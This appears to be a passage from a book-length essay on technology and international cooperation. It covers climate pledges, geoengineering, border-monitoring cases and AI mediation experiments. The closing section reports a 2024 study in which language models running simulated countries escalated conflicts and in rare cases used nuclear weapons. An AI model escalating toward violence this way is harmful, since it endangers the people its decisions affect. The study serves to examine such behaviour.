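The Deccan Chronicle's *UN Warns World on Track for 2.6°C Warming Despite Climate Pledges* (2026) reports that current policies lead to about 2.8°C of warming by 2100, and that fully delivering climate pledges would lower this only to 2.6°C. However, UNEP observes that solar and wind have grown faster since the Paris Agreement than even the most optimistic forecasts.

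A cheaper product does not automatically replace the old one. Solar panels can add to the world's energy supply without closing a coal plant, because the money to build the plant has already been spent and its owner only has to cover fuel and upkeep. A new solar farm competes easily with a new coal plant, but less easily with one that a state-owned company built eight years ago and still owes money on.

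The incumbents also differ from those of 1987. DuPont could expect to make more money from CFC substitutes than from CFCs. Oil companies and oil-exporting states have no similar advantage in solar power, so many of them lose from the switch to it and have the money to resist. In October 2025 members of the International Maritime Organization were about to adopt a charge on shipping emissions. The United States threatened supporters with tariffs and visa restrictions, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn, and the members postponed the vote for a year. The United States also left the Paris Agreement in January 2026.

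Electricity grids are perhaps as important an obstacle. In 2024, the International Energy Agency (IEA) counted at least 1,650 gigawatts of solar, wind and hydropower projects that were at an advanced stage and waiting for a grid connection. New power lines need permits and the consent of people who live along the route, and cheaper solar panels don't make either easier to get.

Trade policy can push prices back up. In 2025 the United States set duties of up to 3,521 percent on some solar panels from Southeast Asia, where Chinese companies had built factories. China makes more than 80 percent of the world's solar panels, and other governments worry about depending on it. They have some reason to, because China could withhold equipment in a dispute. But an embargo on solar panels is less dangerous than one on oil, since installed panels keep working for decades.

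Electricity makes up only about a fifth of the world's final energy use. Electric cars and heat pumps can raise that share, but long-distance flight, cement, much of steelmaking and cattle farming, which emits methane, have no cleaner substitute that is both cheap and ready for use everywhere. In these industries, each country still faces an extra cost similar to the cost of 1 in the example, so its incentive to free-ride has not weakened.

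### Will AI solve climate change?

Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said in October 2024 that the world would miss its climate goals anyway because it was not organised to meet them. He said he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back to save energy.

In 2025, the economist Nicholas Stern and his colleagues estimated in the journal *npj Climate Action* that AI could reduce emissions from electricity, meat and dairy, and cars by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. They considered how AI could help match electricity supply to changing winds and sunshine, improve plant-based proteins and make shared or electric vehicles more attractive. They put the extra emissions from AI's data centres at 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes.

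Even the lowest estimate of the emissions AI would save exceeds the highest estimate of the emissions it would add. The gap between the pledges for 2035 and UNEP's best scenario is 16 billion tonnes, according to Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), which reproduces UNEP's summary. The highest estimate of AI's savings would cover about a third of that gap, or less if countries have already pledged some of those savings.

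The electricity use is also more certain than the benefit, because data centres will use the electricity whether or not anyone adopts the proteins. The IEA estimated in 2025 that all data centres, including those that do no AI work, used 415 terawatt-hours in 2024, about 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. It projected about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030, slightly more than Japan uses today, with AI as the main cause of the increase.

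A trial that Google and American Airlines reported in 2023 shows that financial incentives can remain an obstacle even when the AI works. Contrails, the white lines behind aircraft, trap heat. Pilots on 70 flights used AI forecasts to avoid the layers of air where contrails form, and produced 54 percent less contrail than on comparable flights. Flights that made these detours used about 2 percent more fuel. The climate benefit probably outweighs the harm from the extra fuel, but everyone shares that benefit while the airline pays for the fuel, so it has little reason to make the detours unless a government requires or rewards them.

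A much more capable AI could do more, for example by inventing a cheap way to make steel without coal or to take carbon dioxide out of the air. Companies would buy the steel out of self-interest, as they do solar panels. Carbon removal would still need someone to pay for it, unless the captured carbon became valuable, because people benefit from the removal whether or not they pay.

### A thin layer of reflecting particles

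If countries can't cut emissions quickly enough, they could try to cool the planet directly by reflecting a little sunlight back into space, which is called *solar geoengineering*. The best-studied method is stratospheric aerosol injection, in which aircraft would release sulphur dioxide about 20 kilometres up. The gas would turn into tiny droplets that reflect sunlight for a year or so before falling out.

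Volcanic eruptions have shown that putting sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere cools the Earth. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines put about 15 million tonnes there in 1991, and the world was up to 0.5°C cooler for the next year or two.

The particles would not remove carbon dioxide, which would continue to make the oceans more acidic. They would also change rainfall by different amounts in different regions. Because the particles speed up the reactions in which leftover chlorine destroys ozone, the 2022 ozone assessment found that they could deepen the Antarctic ozone hole and slow its recovery, according to NOAA.

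Solar geoengineering would be cheap. In 2018 Wake Smith and Gernot Wagner estimated that a small programme, built around a new type of high-altitude aircraft, would cost an average of about $2.25 billion a year over its first 15 years. Smith later put the cost of a larger programme at about $18 billion a year for each degree of cooling. India's military budget is more than four times that. Both estimates cover aircraft and material, but not the harm from side effects or compensation for it.

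### When one country can act for everyone

The economist Martin Weitzman called the political difficulty with solar geoengineering the *free driver* problem. If one country can afford to act alone, the country that wants the most cooling can choose the temperature for everyone, and may cool the planet too much. With free-riding, by contrast, countries do too little because action is expensive.

In this example, hot country A would like the world to be 1°C warmer than before industrialisation, and cold country B would prefer 2°C. Without geoengineering, warming would reach 2.5°C. Each country's yearly damage is $100 billion times the square of the distance, in degrees, from its preferred temperature, and cooling costs $18 billion per degree. The damage figures are invented. The table is in billions of dollars a year.

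| World temperature | Damage to A | Damage to B | Cost of cooling | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C (no cooling) | 225 | 25 | 0 | 250 |
| 1.5°C (compromise) | 25 | 25 | 18 | 68 |
| 1.0°C (A's preference) | 0 | 100 | 27 | 127 |

A can avoid damage of 225 by spending 27, so it gains by acting alone. (Strictly, A would stop just short of 1.0°C, because the last bit of cooling costs more than the damage it prevents.) But B's damage rises from 25 to 100. Their combined losses are still smaller than if nobody had acted, and a compromise would reduce them further.

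At 1.5°C, A's damage and costs would be 43 instead of 27, so A would need at least 16 from B to accept a deal. B would save 75, so the bargaining range is any yearly payment between 16 and 75, which would leave both better off. The commitment problem is also milder than in a war between a rising and a declining power, because satellites can measure the particles and B can stop paying if A sprays too much.

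Agreeing on the facts may be harder. If B has a drought in the third year, its government may blame A, and climate scientists might need decades of data to tell whether A caused it. B's voters might also refuse to pay a neighbour to stop tampering with their weather. Many real countries that would have to agree, such as India and Pakistan, already distrust each other for other reasons.

B could also threaten to warm the planet again by releasing a short-lived greenhouse gas, which would be cheaper than war. Researchers call this counter-geoengineering. If it costs as little as cooling, A has a reason to spray more and B has a reason to release more gas. Some economists who have modelled this expect it to end in a clash, while others think the prospect of such a race would lead both sides to negotiate before it began.

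Weitzman proposed that countries vote on the level of cooling and that any increase require a supermajority, so that no single country could decide on more cooling alone. This would work only if the free driver, which by definition can act without anyone's agreement, accepted the result.

Weitzman's problem may be less severe than the cost figures imply. The political scientist Joshua Horton has argued that a country can't fix the climate secretly or quickly by itself. It would have to fly aircraft for decades from visible bases, and more powerful states could impose sanctions or shoot the aircraft down. On this view, a small country could not be a free driver. A nuclear-armed power with a large economy probably could, since others would hesitate to attack its aircraft, and disputes involving such powers would also be the most dangerous.

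### If the flights stop

The particles last a year or two, while much of the carbon dioxide stays for centuries. Anyone who starts a large programme without cutting emissions therefore has to continue it for a very long time. If it stopped suddenly, the warming it had masked would return, which scientists call *termination shock*.

Suppose the particles are holding warming at 1.0°C instead of 2.5°C. If the flights stopped, most of the other 1.5°C would return within a decade or two, several times faster than the recent warming of about 0.25°C per decade. Farmers and ecosystems would have much less time to adjust than if nobody had sprayed.

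Andy Parker and Peter Irvine argued in 2018 that this danger is easy to exaggerate. The particles already in the air would give governments some months to restart the flights, and a few countries with spare aircraft could take over if one stopped. A government that wanted to stop could also reduce the dose slowly. This argument deals well with interruptions caused by strikes, elections and even the collapse of one participating state.

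It would work less well against a world war or a severe pandemic, which could disable every country able to fly the mission. In 2013 the risk researcher Seth Baum and his colleagues called this a double catastrophe, in which rapid warming hits people already struggling to recover from the first disaster. Solar geoengineering can therefore ease the climate problem while making other existential threats worse. It also depends on the lasting peace that the technologies in the earlier cases were supposed to bring about.

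### Research, start-ups and bans

Scientists disagree about whether to study solar geoengineering. The US National Academies recommended in 2021 that the country spend $100 million to $200 million on research over five years. Supporters of research argue that some government may turn to geoengineering in desperation after a terrible heatwave, and that it would be better to know the risks by then. Research is also the best way to find out whether the method has an unacceptable flaw.

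In 2022, the political scientist Frank Biermann and others organised an open letter calling for an international agreement not to use solar geoengineering. They asked governments to stop funding its development and to ban outdoor experiments. In their view, no existing institution could control the technology fairly, and poorer countries would have little say. They also fear that even the hope of a cheap fix will weaken commitment to cutting emissions.

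Survey experiments offer some evidence against the fear that solar geoengineering would become an excuse not to cut emissions. In several of them, people who learned about it did not become less willing to support emission cuts, and in a German study they bought slightly more carbon offsets. But governments and fossil fuel companies have the most reason to use that excuse, and experiments on the public provide little evidence of how they would behave.

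Governments disagree about solar geoengineering. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency announced a programme worth about £57 million in May 2025, including small outdoor experiments. In 2024, Tennessee banned the release of substances to change the weather or the intensity of sunlight. Florida followed in June 2025, with penalties of up to five years in prison and fines of up to $100,000, and Louisiana also passed a ban that year. Support for these laws came partly from people who believe that ordinary contrails come from a secret spraying programme.

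Private companies are already attempting solar geoengineering while the debate over it continues. Make Sunsets, an American start-up, launches balloons filled with sulphur dioxide and sells "cooling credits" to pay for them. The amounts are far too small to affect the climate, but Mexico announced a ban in January 2023 after the company had released balloons there without permission, and the US Environmental Protection Agency demanded information about its activities in April 2025.

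Stardust Solutions, a company founded by former Israeli government scientists, raised $60 million in October 2025 to develop its own reflective particle and the equipment to spread it. Its chief executive told Politico that outdoor tests could begin as early as April 2026, inside a modified aircraft that would not release the particles into the air.

Stardust says it would work only for governments. That would exclude the individual billionaire people sometimes worry about, but a single government could still act as the free driver. A ban in Florida would not stop a foreign government from hiring the company to spray particles over the tropics, and stratospheric winds would then carry them around the world.

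## Sensors and maps in four border disputes

Two countries that dispute a border have to agree on where the line runs, and each has to trust the other to stay on its own side. Technology can help with both. Surveyors can fix a line to within a metre, and sensors can detect anyone who crosses it. Sensors helped Egypt and Israel carry out a military withdrawal in the 1970s, and American negotiators used a flight simulator to draw part of Bosnia's internal boundary in 1995. Eritrea and Ethiopia, and later Thailand and Cambodia, had better surveying tools, but their disputes continued.

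### American sensors in the Sinai

Israel had occupied the Sinai, an Egyptian peninsula, since 1967. Egypt attacked in October 1973, and after the war the two governments agreed to pull their armies apart. Israel withdrew about 20 kilometres from the Suez Canal in early 1974. The next step was harder because it involved the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main routes across the Sinai for tanks and supply trucks.

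Giving up the passes created a commitment problem for Israel, since it could not easily take them back if Egypt broke its word. Shimon Peres, the Israeli defence minister, said in March 1975 that Israel needed twelve hours' warning of an attack and that the proposed deal would leave it only six. The talks failed that month. Israel also wanted to keep a listening station in the Giddi Pass and demanded that Egypt formally renounce belligerency, which President Anwar Sadat could not risk doing in front of other Arab governments.

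Vannoni (1998), in *Sensors in the Sinai*, describes how the two sides resolved this disagreement. Sadat opposed leaving an Israeli station in the passes but said in June that he might accept Americans there. Israel then asked for American civilians to run a warning system, and Sadat agreed that Israel could keep its station if Egypt got one too. Egypt and Israel signed the Sinai II agreement on 4 September 1975.

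The American team, called the Sinai Field Mission, had to be ready by 22 February 1976, when Israel was due to hand over the passes. Its contractor, a Texas electronics company, had the system working 28 days after construction began.

The system covered 620 square kilometres. A field of sensors lay at each end of each pass, and observers at three watch stations monitored three of the four fields. The fourth had no watch station because the builders couldn't find the rocks marking the planned site of the base camp and built it elsewhere, out of sight of the field. A remote-controlled television camera eventually covered that field.

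Most of the 200 to 300 sensors picked up ground vibrations, and could detect a vehicle at 500 metres and a person at 50. Technicians set them in strings of three leading away from the road. A light vehicle triggered only the nearest sensor, while a heavy one also triggered those farther out, so operators could estimate a vehicle's weight. Other sensors used microphones, infrared beams, magnetic detectors or cables under the road.

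A sensor alarm showed the observers only where to look. They then tried to identify the intruder with binoculars or a night scope, and could identify vehicles up to 20 kilometres away by day and 5 kilometres at night. If they saw a violation, the mission sent the same unencrypted teletype message to Israel, Egypt and the United Nations, usually within minutes. Each government therefore knew what the Americans had told the other.

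The observers were essential because about 6,000 authorised vehicles drove through the sensor fields every month. Gazelles, low-flying helicopters and rodents that chewed the connectors also set off alarms. Torgerson's December 1976 newspaper report, *Camels not deterred by surveillance*, described operators who could recognise a camel by the spacing of marks on a paper chart. Nobody had explained the agreement to the Bedouin who owned the camels. The Bedouin kept crossing the zone to find water, and some stole the television camera's batteries.

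### Ninety violations

In almost four years, the mission reported 90 violations, or about two a month, none of which showed hostile intent. It attributed 67 to Israel and two to Egypt. Another 19 were flights by unidentified aircraft, and two were intrusions by unidentified people.

The position of the sensors explains much of the gap between these figures, which do not show that Egypt kept its word better. The eastern sensor fields touched the Israeli line, so an Israeli driver who strayed across it set off an alarm at once. The western fields were about eight kilometres from the Egyptian line, and Egyptian soldiers could cross into the buffer zone without the Americans noticing. Owen Roberts, the mission's deputy director, attributed the gap to national character in an interview in ADST's *Sinai Reader*, a collection of diplomats' oral histories. He thought Israelis were more inclined to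 hop in a jeep and explore, which may also be true.

A joint commission of Egyptian and Israeli representatives, chaired by a UN official, met monthly to deal with violations. Most problems were easy to fix. On the first day, for example, American inspectors found several forbidden weapons at the Israeli listening station, and Israel had removed them by the time the inspectors returned three days later.

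The mission may have been more useful when nobody had broken the rules. Early on, when Israeli soldiers practised with small arms or Egyptian builders set off explosives, the other side feared that fighting had resumed. The Americans could quickly tell them what the noise was. Both armies later began to give advance notice of exercises through the mission.

The UN force in the buffer zone could not have done this as fast. According to Roberts, its five national contingents often disagreed about what kind of aircraft had flown overhead, or whether one had come at all. Their commander might wait two or three days for all the reports, while a military jet could reach Cairo or Tel Aviv in minutes.

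### Did the sensors make the difference?

The mission cost $92.7 million up to January 1980, including $21 million for setup, or about $24 million a year on average. This was cheap if it prevented a war, but both governments already had good reasons to separate their armies. In the winter after the 1973 war, Israel had to keep about 100,000 soldiers on the far side of the canal, and its economy fell to 70 percent of capacity. Sadat had turned from the Soviet Union, his main arms supplier, to the United States, which could help him recover land without fighting. The United States also gave Israel assurances about its oil supply and military aid.

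American officials also gave the sensors little credit. Congress's audit office visited in 1977 and concluded that the American presence mattered more than the surveillance and reporting. The mission could have used more automation and fewer people, but the desire for a credible American presence always outweighed the savings. *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, a State Department history that the CIA later released, lists many reasons for the mission's success and puts Egypt and Israel's determination to honour the agreement first.

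General Ensio Siilasvuo of Finland, who had commanded the UN force, wrote that the mission added very little security, covered a tiny part of the desert and used old-fashioned equipment. Vannoni replies that the passes were the part of the desert that mattered, and that simple equipment was easier for both armies to understand and trust. Neither man is neutral, since Siilasvuo was defending his own troops and Vannoni worked at an American national laboratory that promotes this kind of monitoring.

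But wanting to disengage had not been enough for Israel and Egypt in March 1975. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, said afterwards that he had not wanted the American role and accepted it only when it became clear there would be no agreement without it. His account is believable because he was admitting to a commitment he would have preferred to avoid, so the Americans were probably necessary. The sensors were less important, though without them the observers would have seen little at night and been less valuable to Israel and Egypt.

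Later events also suggest that the sensors helped during one stage of the peace, but that the peace did not depend on them. In Weinberg's terms, they helped buy time for politics. Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty in March 1979, and the mission shut down the sensors in January 1980, when Israeli forces left the area of the passes. The mission then inspected bases from the ground and the air until Israel completed its withdrawal in April 1982. The multinational force that replaced it used watch posts and patrols but no remote sensors, and the peace held.

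In May 1978, Israel's president asked General Siilasvuo whether Israel could trust the Egyptians. Siilasvuo answered that he would not trust anybody, and advised Israel to build economic and other ties that would give Egypt an interest in keeping the agreement.

### Flying over Bosnia at Dayton

In November 1995, the presidents of Bosnia, Croatia and Serbia met at an air force base near Dayton, Ohio, to end the war in Bosnia. The sides had already settled the hardest question of principle in September, when they agreed to divide the country between a federation of Bosniaks (Bosnian Muslims) and Croats, with 51 percent of the land, and a Serb entity, with 49 percent.

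NATO had bombed the Bosnian Serbs in late August and September. FAMA Collection's *U.S. Shuttle Diplomacy* quotes Madeleine Albright, then the American ambassador to the UN, as saying that the strikes made diplomacy easier and that Slobodan Milosevic, the Serbian president, was anxious to escape economic sanctions. According to Transitions' *A New Bosnia With Peace in View*, Milosevic met the chief American negotiator, Richard Holbrooke, just after the first strikes and did not mention them for two hours. He seems to have wanted a deal for his own reasons, while the bombing weakened the Bosnian Serbs who might have blocked one.

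The negotiators still had to turn percentages into a line on the ground. The US Defense Mapping Agency brought a terrain simulator called PowerScene, which laid satellite images and maps over a three-dimensional model of Bosnia. Nextgov's *New Mapping Tools Aid Bosnian Mission* compares it to a flight simulation game. The user flew over the model with a joystick and could check what was visible from any hill.

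PowerScene's best-known contribution was to the Gorazde corridor. Gorazde was a Bosniak town in the east, surrounded by Serb-held land. The Bosnian government wanted a corridor eight miles wide to connect it with Sarajevo, while the Serbs offered three miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Balkan Accord* (1995). In mountains, a few enemy gunners on a ridge above the road can close even a wide corridor. Negotiators flying along the road on a screen can see which ridges matter, widen the corridor there and give up land elsewhere.

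On the night of 16 November, Milosevic sat down at the simulator with two American generals, who negotiated for the Bosniaks. The Balkans journalist Tihomir Loza reports that they drank a good deal of Scotch and settled after 2 a.m. on a corridor with an average width of 8.3 kilometres.

Aviation Week's *Satellite Data Plays Key Role in Bosnia Peace Treaty* called the simulator crucial to the agreement. The corridor's width is poor evidence for this, because negotiators with a paper map who split the difference between three and eight miles would have reached a similar figure, 5.5 miles, or 8.9 kilometres. PowerScene probably helped more in settling the corridor's shape than its width.

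The simulator did not settle every territorial question. None of the top Bosniak leaders was in the room that night. In *Richard Holbrooke on the Dayton Peace Accords*, Holbrooke recalls that three days later Milosevic was still arguing over land near Gorazde with Haris Silajdzic, the Bosnian prime minister. Silajdzic asked for the small town of Ustikolina because Bosnia's oldest mosque was there. Milosevic told him that the Bosnian Serbs had blown it up. Silajdzic said that the site was still sacred, and Milosevic gave way. The simulator could have shown them the town, but not why it mattered to Silajdzic.

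### When an accurate map caused trouble

The mapping team also calculated how much of Bosnia each side would get. *Camber Corporation Provides ArcInfo Support to Bosnian Peace Talks* (Aldridge, 1996) describes how the team traced each proposed line into a computer, which calculated the areas. In one eight-hour period, the team measured more than thirty possible land swaps. Nobody could have kept track of the 51–49 split by eye with so many small trades.

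But one of these measurements nearly broke up the talks. By 18 November, Milosevic had conceded so much that the federation's share had grown to 55 percent. The Americans knew this and had not told him. They put the figure on a poster to persuade the Bosnian president, Alija Izetbegovic, that he was winning. Milosevic visited Izetbegovic unexpectedly and saw the poster sticking out from behind a couch. He accused the Americans of tricking him, refused for hours to concede anything more, and from then on insisted on going back to 51 percent.

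This deal had been moving forward partly because one side did not know how much land it was giving away, though better information normally helps two sides agree. The mapping team could restore the agreed percentage, but the negotiators had to find somebody willing to give up the land. They first took it mostly from territory that Croatian forces had captured, without asking the Croatians, and that agreement lasted 37 minutes.

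A dispute over Brcko, a town in northern Bosnia, almost ended the conference. A narrow strip of land there joined the two halves of the Serb territory. The Serbs wanted to widen it, and the Bosnian government wanted it for itself. The negotiators examined the strip in the simulator too, with a general at the joystick and enough detail to show goat paths, according to The Independent. The simulator did not produce an agreement, because the two sides did not disagree about the terrain. Any strip wide enough to connect the Serb territory would have left the Bosnian government without the town.

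On the last morning, Milosevic offered to let an arbitrator decide Brcko a year later, and the others accepted. This resembled Fearon's idea of drawing lots for a throne, because each side could hope to win and no leader had to give the town away himself. In 1999 the arbitrators made Brcko a self-governing district that belongs to both halves of Bosnia.

Aldridge recounts that the final computer map, plotted in a hurry and probably with the wrong projection, showed the line north of the village of Odzak instead of south of it. The presidents therefore initialled a map on which the team had drawn the boundary by hand in marker pen.

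PowerScene then became more useful than it had been during the talks. Nobody had to make a political concession at this stage, so a tool that showed the terrain accurately could help. The team checked the line on all 51 detailed map sheets, moving it to avoid villages and to follow high ground near roads where snipers had been a problem. They recalculated the percentages after each sheet. NATO sent about 60,000 soldiers to enforce the settlement.

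### Coordinates that Ethiopia would not accept

Eritrea and Ethiopia fought a war from May 1998 to June 2000 that began around Badme, a small town with little economic value. Tens of thousands of soldiers died. In December 2000 the two governments agreed to let an independent panel, the Eritrea-Ethiopia Boundary Commission, decide the border, and to accept its decision as final and binding. The commission had to apply international law and three colonial treaties, signed in 1900, 1902 and 1908. It had no power to move the line to make it fairer.

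The commission announced the border in April 2002. Both governments welcomed the decision at first, partly because it left unclear which side Badme was on. Ethiopia objected when it emerged that the line put the town in Eritrea. Prime Minister Meles Zenawi wrote to the UN Secretary-General in September 2003, calling the decision illegal and unjust and asking for another way to settle the disputed parts.

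Ethiopia reasonably complained that the line would divide communities in some places. Surveyors often adjust a border slightly for this reason when they put up pillars. But the commission had no authority to do so unless both governments agreed, and Eritrea saw no reason to reopen a case it had won. The land had little monetary value, but it was hard for Meles to give up because Ethiopian soldiers had died for Badme and his government had told the public that the town was Ethiopian.

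The dispute kept surveyors from placing pillars along much of the border. In November 2006 the commission instead used aerial photographs and a computer model of the terrain to work out where the pillars should stand, and published the coordinates, which were accurate to one metre. It gave the two governments a year to put up the pillars themselves. When they did not, the commission declared at the end of November 2007 that the coordinates alone marked the border. Eritrea accepted this, but Ethiopia called it "legal nonsense".

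This was a good surveying solution because the commission could calculate positions even if Ethiopia kept surveyors out of Badme. But the commission could not make the Ethiopian army leave, and a more accurate coordinate would not have helped. UN peacekeepers withdrew in 2008 after Eritrea cut off their fuel, and the two armies stayed where they were. The armies fought again near the Eritrean town of Tsorona in June 2016.

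A change of government broke the deadlock. Abiy Ahmed became Ethiopia's prime minister in April 2018, and the ruling coalition announced in June that it would fully accept the commission's decision. In July he flew to Eritrea, where he and President Isaias Afwerki declared the state of war over. The commission's coordinates had not changed for more than ten years. Abiy had less to lose by accepting them than his predecessors had, and he shared an enemy with Isaias in the Tigray People's Liberation Front, the party that had dominated Ethiopian politics during the war and still ran the region next to Badme.

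Even then, Ethiopia did not hand over Badme immediately. Eritrean forces took it during the civil war in Tigray, which began in November 2020, while fighting on Abiy's side. Abiy made peace with the Tigrayan leaders in 2022 without including Eritrea, and relations between the two governments worsened again.

By 2026, Ethiopia and Eritrea were accusing each other of preparing for war. In February, Ethiopia's foreign minister, Gedion Timothewos, wrote to his Eritrean counterpart to demand that Eritrea withdraw its troops from Ethiopian territory and stop working with armed groups in Ethiopia. Eritrea called the accusations false. Gedion also offered talks, including on access to the sea through the port of Assab. Ethiopia lost its coastline when Eritrea became independent in 1993, and Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed has said since 2023 that it needs to regain access to the Red Sea. Assab lies well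 inside Eritrea, so a better survey of the border would not settle this part of the dispute.

### Two maps of the Thai–Cambodian border

Thailand and Cambodia share a land border of about 800 kilometres. In treaties of 1904 and 1907, France, which ruled Cambodia, agreed on the line with Siam, as Thailand was then called. The 1904 treaty says that along much of the Dangrek mountains the border follows the watershed, the line that separates rain flowing north from rain flowing south. French officers then mapped the border at a scale of 1:200,000, but in some places their line does not follow the watershed.

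The best-known example is Preah Vihear, an ancient temple on a cliff. A French map puts it in Cambodia, but Thailand argued that the border followed the watershed, which would put the temple in Thailand. The International Court of Justice ruled for Cambodia in 1962 because Siam had received the map and had not objected to it for decades. In 2013 the court added that Cambodia's territory includes the whole promontory the temple stands on.

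Cambodia says the French maps also define the rest of the border. It cites a 2000 agreement in which both governments listed the treaties and the maps resulting from the French-Siamese commissions' work as the basis for a joint survey. Thailand replies that the wording of the treaties comes first and that the court's ruling applies only to the area around the temple. It uses its own 1:50,000 maps.

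Because the maps differ in scale, a line half a millimetre thick covers 100 metres of ground on the French map and 25 metres on the Thai one. A soldier can't use the French map to tell which side of a small temple or ridge he is standing on. But Thailand can't settle the argument by showing that its maps are more accurate, because a badly drawn line can still be the legal border if two governments agree to it.

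On 14 and 15 June 2025, the two countries' Joint Boundary Commission met in Phnom Penh and approved the locations that survey teams had agreed on for 45 of the border's 74 old pillars. It also approved the use of LiDAR, in which an aircraft fires laser pulses at the ground and times their return. Enough pulses pass between the leaves to map the ground under a forest, so surveyors can find a watershed without cutting down trees or walking through minefields.

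This was real progress, but much of it concerned places where the two sides had less to argue about. Nearly 200 kilometres of the border in the east, including Preah Vihear, have no pillars. Cambodia had also decided to take four disputed areas to the International Court of Justice, and kept them off the commission's agenda. Three are small temples, and the fourth is near the point where both countries meet Laos. A Cambodian soldier had died in a clash there on 28 May. Thailand does not accept the court's jurisdiction.

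LiDAR could even make the dispute worse. It can locate the watershed almost exactly and so show how far the French line departs from it. Each government would then know how much land it would lose by accepting the other's rule.

The armies fought for five days in late July 2025, until the two governments agreed to a ceasefire in Malaysia under pressure from President Trump. At least 48 people died and about 300,000 fled their homes. The governments signed a fuller agreement in October. That month the boundary commission also agreed to put temporary markers along a stretch of the border where villagers from both countries claimed the same land.

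In November, a landmine injured Thai soldiers, and Thailand suspended the October agreement. It accused Cambodia of laying new mines, while Cambodia said the mines were left over from earlier wars. Better monitoring might have helped here, since an inspector can often tell a new mine from an old one. Fighting resumed in December and lasted nearly three weeks. About 100 people died, and more than half a million fled.

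A second ceasefire, on 27 December, left troops where they stood and called for the survey to resume, but the survey stalled. In January 2026, Cambodia's government said that Thai soldiers had occupied Cambodian villages and closed them off with shipping containers and barbed wire. It said it would not recognise a border changed by force, and asked for the boundary commission to meet that month. Thailand's foreign ministry replied that the land was Thai, and that keeping troops in place followed the ceasefire and was not occupation. Thailand also said that the commission could not meet until a new government took office after the election of 8 February.

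Each government could therefore claim to be keeping the agreement. Cambodia had a reason to hurry, because the longer Thai troops stay in the villages, the harder they may be to remove. Thailand had less reason to, since its soldiers already held the ground. Laser mapping would not change either government's incentive.

### The obstacle in each case

In the Sinai, the obstacle was distrust over whether the terms would be kept. Egypt and Israel both wanted Israel to leave the passes, and the Americans could warn Israel if Egypt moved in.

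Part of the obstacle at Gorazde was missing information about which land made the road safe, and PowerScene supplied it. At Brcko, both sides knew the land but refused each other's terms, so they agreed on a way to decide later.

Ethiopia refused the result. It had promised to accept the commission's border before knowing where it ran, and then would not give up Badme.

Thailand and Cambodia lack some information, and the dispute over mines shows that they also distrust each other's compliance. But the main obstacle is again refusal, because each rejects the other's rule for turning measurements into a border. A LiDAR survey can measure the height of a ridge to within centimetres, but it cannot settle who owns the ridge until the two countries agree on whether the French map or the watershed determines the border.

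## AI as mediator and crisis adviser

Mediators help governments such as Thailand's and Cambodia's agree on a rule, and researchers have tested whether language models (AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, such as ChatGPT) can do part of that job. Other researchers have put language models in charge of imaginary countries or asked them for advice in imaginary crises.

### The Habermas Machine

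The best-known mediation experiment took place in Britain. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, describe a system that they named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions would come to agree. The Habermas Machine works like a mediator who talks to each party in a separate room. Groups of about five people discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16:

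1. Each member privately wrote a short opinion.
2. One language model drafted many possible group statements. A second model predicted how each member would rank them, and the system held a simulated election to choose the best.
3. The members ranked the leading drafts and privately criticised the winner.
4. The system used the criticisms to write revised statements. The members ranked these too, then chose between the original winner and the revised one.

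The experiments involved 5,734 people. To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers appointed one member of each of 75 groups as mediator and promised a generous bonus for every statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 percent of the time. The margin was narrow, and the human mediators were amateurs who had no chance to revise their statements after hearing criticism.

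The researchers measured convergence by subtracting the smaller camp's share of the group from the larger camp's. This gap grew by about eight percentage points on average. In a group of five, one person joining the larger camp widens it by 40 points, so the average effect equals one person switching in one of every five groups. People who only read each other's opinions did not converge, which suggests that mediation helped. But views converged about as much when the human mediator's statement won, so the procedure may matter more than the AI.

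The team also ran an online citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. Support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 percent, but views on Brexit did not change. The disputes over Badme and Brcko are probably more like Brexit than the voting age, so views on them may also be hard to shift.

Later work has mostly tried to extend the method to more people. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) repeats the original team's view that the main benefit is fast, fair, large-scale deliberation, not superhuman mediation. Participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, so *Habermolt* (2026) proposes letting AI representatives deliberate for them. If governments did this, it would be unclear whether a deal between their AI representatives bound anyone.

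Some critics object to consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument that Habermas never wanted deliberation to aim at consensus, and that optimising for it may conflict with people's freedom to reason for themselves. Other critics say a technical solution takes the politics out of the dispute, which is also a common complaint about Weinberg's technological fixes.

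### When the parties have a reason to lie

The British volunteers had little to gain by misstating their views and gave up nothing by approving a statement. Tessler and colleagues say that participants must be prepared to contribute in good faith, but governments in a dispute often have a reason not to.

In the earlier example, A would accept 45 or more of a prize worth 100, and B would concede up to 75. Suppose an AI mediator privately asks each side for its limit and proposes the midpoint. If both are honest, A gets 60. But if A claims to need 65, the midpoint becomes 70, so A gains 10 by lying. B has the same incentive and might claim it can concede only 55. If both lie, the mediator finds no overlap and reports that no deal is possible, although both sides would accept any split that gives A between 45 and 75.

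A human mediator would have the same problem, and drafting better statements doesn't remove it. The Habermas Machine therefore helps people who have overlooked what they have in common. It has not been shown to overcome private information between rivals, and the Brexit result gives little reason to expect it to overcome an unwillingness to compromise.

The United Nations has used related software in real peace processes, mainly to consult the public. Starting in 2020, its mission in Libya held online dialogues in which up to about 1,000 Libyans typed answers to questions and a program sorted the answers in real time. This gave mediators a quick picture of public opinion, but officers from the two sides negotiated the October 2020 ceasefire in Geneva. Even with this information about public opinion, the factions could not agree on the rules or on who could run in the elections planned for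 December 2021, so the elections did not take place.

### Language models in charge of countries

In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five language models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, run imaginary countries. Each simulation had eight countries, all played by the same model, which chose among 27 actions ranging from negotiations to nuclear attack over 14 simulated days. Every model escalated at first, and none had de-escalated by the end. In rare cases a country used nuclear weapons. The most aggressive model was a version of GPT-4 that had not had the usual training on human feedback.

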